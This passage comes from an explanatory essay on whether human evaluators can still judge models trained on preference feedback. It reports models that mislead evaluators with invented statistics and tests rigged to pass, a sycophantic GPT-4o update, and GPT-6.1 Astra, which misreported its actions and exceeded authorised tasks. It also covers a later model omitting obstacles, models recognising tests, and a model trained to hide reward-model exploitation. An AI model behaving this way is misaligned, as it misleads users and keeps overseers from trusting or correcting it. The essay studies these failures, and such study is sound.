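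They trained on the reading task twice, with different reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

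Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. They judged responses from before and after training without knowing which model had written them, and had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so most evaluators could only have skimmed them.

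| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' accuracy barely improved. Evaluators judging the model trained with the specific reward were wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

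The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, individually became less accurate. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

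When the trained models were wrong in the reading task, their arguments were more consistent than the original models' and used invented statistics or selective quotations. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

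Under these conditions, choosing between models by approval could favor a much less accurate model. Suppose that, on the reading task with the general reward, evaluators approve 80% of correct answers from either model. If the trained model is right half the time and evaluators approve 70.2% of its wrong answers, its approval rate is 75%. A model whose wrong answers they approve only 46.7% of the time would have to be right about 85% of the time to match it.

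Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training but did not report how people's errors changed during it, so we can't tell from their results whether an earlier checkpoint would have avoided the problem. The results do show that human approval could have led a developer to keep the later model.

### A critique and a partial replication

Later work casts serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut off the stories in the reading task after a few hundred tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all.

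Under those conditions, the model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so a plausible argument was one of the few things left to reward. In Chandna and colleagues' reproduction, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers.

They then reran the reading task with the general reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, the opposite of the original pattern. This suggests that further training can help when the evaluator has the evidence to judge an answer.

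When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline may have depended on the choice of model or prompt. The programming task has a milder form of the same problem, because the code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their results don't overturn the finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers, but they weaken the claim that standard training produces this effect. Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues reply that the Wen paper never mentions these restrictions, which they regard as bugs.

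Both positions fit the calculation with a biased evaluator. Withholding the story reduces a, the true gain that training can achieve, and increases b, the reward available from persuasion, while restoring it does the reverse. On this reading, the experiment is evidence about tasks in which neither the model nor the evaluator has enough information, and its percentages aren't estimates for preference training in general. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

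### A flawed update that passed its tests

An update to GPT-4o shows that scores can fail to reveal a problem in a widely used product. OpenAI finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

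OpenAI trained the update with reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals, so the case doesn't directly test DPO or a limit on epochs. One new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't suggest that the training run was too long. A shorter run might have produced milder sycophancy, but the rewards were pushing the model in the wrong direction from the start.

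The failure bears more closely on how developers choose which model to keep. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small user trial suggested users liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against positive scores, and it decided to release the model.

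Some testers sensed a problem before the release, and OpenAI concluded within two days of completing it that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The scores didn't reveal the problem because they measured whether users liked the responses, which is a poor way to detect flattery. This case supports the pessimistic claim that damage can raise a model's score, but not the stronger claim that people couldn't detect the damage.

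The quick discovery also depended on ChatGPT's large user base, which was 500 million people each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A developer who waits for users to find a flaw exposes them to it first, and users may not notice a subtle factual error as quickly as a change in tone.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block releases over behavioural concerns even when user trials look good. The optimistic argument relies on this kind of improvement, though it came after the failure and targets a problem OpenAI now knows about.

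### A release that internal tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of its own test results. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking for further instructions.

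The tests found these problems even though the model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was better at complex tasks and less likely to leave them unfinished. A score based only on completed tasks could have favoured releasing it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems did not publicly name.

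An evaluator needs a record of what the model did to detect a false report of an action. Tests that use such a record give the evaluator evidence that doesn't depend on the model's explanation, much as restoring the full story did in the reading experiment. They therefore support the view that evaluators can keep up with more capable models, at least on tasks that leave a reliable record.

The case provides little evidence about short preference training itself. The coverage doesn't describe how OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra, but reinforcement learning probably played a part, because OpenAI mentions it in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. According to that overview, GPT-6 Astra was better than an earlier model at staying within its authorised scope, so OpenAI already knew about this concern and tested for it. OpenAI has not yet found what caused the decline in GPT-6.1. Whatever limits it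 had placed on training did not prevent the problem, and separate checks caught it afterwards.

A successful detection also gives no information about the flaws the same tests missed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes OpenAI's findings about a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results may overstate how well it will behave in ordinary use. Mowshowitz concludes that unchanged scores could hide a decline, which is plausible but hard to confirm from the scores alone.

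### Whether assistance can keep evaluators ahead

People may be able to judge stronger models with help from other models. An assistant model can split a difficult question into smaller ones, write test cases for a program, criticise an answer or argue the opposite side in a debate. Wen and colleagues list all four approaches but note that most studies of them hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter most here.

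Even partial help for evaluators could be valuable. In the calculation above, an evaluator with bias b loses b²/2 of the possible gain, so halving the bias from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the loss from 0.125 to 0.031. The kind of help needed depends on the error. A tool that checks quotations would expose invented evidence in the reading task but would miss real quotations taken out of context. More thorough test cases would catch many of the faulty programs without anyone having to understand the code.

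Researchers often test detection methods on flaws they have planted, because they then know the right answer. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit biases in reward models while concealing that it does so. Four teams had investigated a similar model with a hidden objective in an earlier exercise. The public version lets other researchers compare auditing techniques on the same problem.

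Success on a planted flaw may not carry over to one that arises during ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe to detect faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, and it ranked a faulty program above a sound one 99.3% of the time. On the models from Wen's experiment, the probe did little better than chance. The two kinds of model differed in many ways, so this single comparison doesn't show that probes fail on every unintended flaw, but it does mean developers need to test assistance on unintended errors before relying on it to choose checkpoints.

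### Observations that would favour each view

The most direct test would be to score the same series of DPO checkpoints twice, once with the evaluator developers normally use and once with a much more careful one, and to repeat this at several model sizes. The careful evaluator could have unlimited time, full access to sources, and tasks with independently verified answers. If both scores peaked at about the same checkpoint in every model, that would strongly support the optimistic view. If the ordinary score peaked later than the careful one, and the gap widened as models became more capable, that would favour the pessimistic view.

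Such an experiment should also measure how often ordinary evaluators approve wrong answers at each checkpoint. If that rate stayed level or fell as models became more capable, it would suggest that evaluators could still judge the answers. A rising rate would be a warning even if average quality was still improving, because evaluators would be losing the ability to detect a later decline.

Researchers could test whether an old training budget allows more change in a stronger model by training models of several sizes on the same pairs with the same settings, then comparing the KL divergence and specific behaviours. Similar changes at every size would support reusing the budget. If stronger models changed much more, developers would have to shorten their runs, and if they changed less, the old budget would be stricter than intended.

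Assisted evaluation needs to be tested on errors that models make naturally, rather than planted ones. People with and without assistance could judge the same responses while separate experts established the correct answers. If assistance kept people from approving many wrong answers, even from the strongest models, that would support the claim that evaluators improve fast enough. Finding that assistance mainly made people more confident, or that the assistant missed the same errors they did, would count against the claim.
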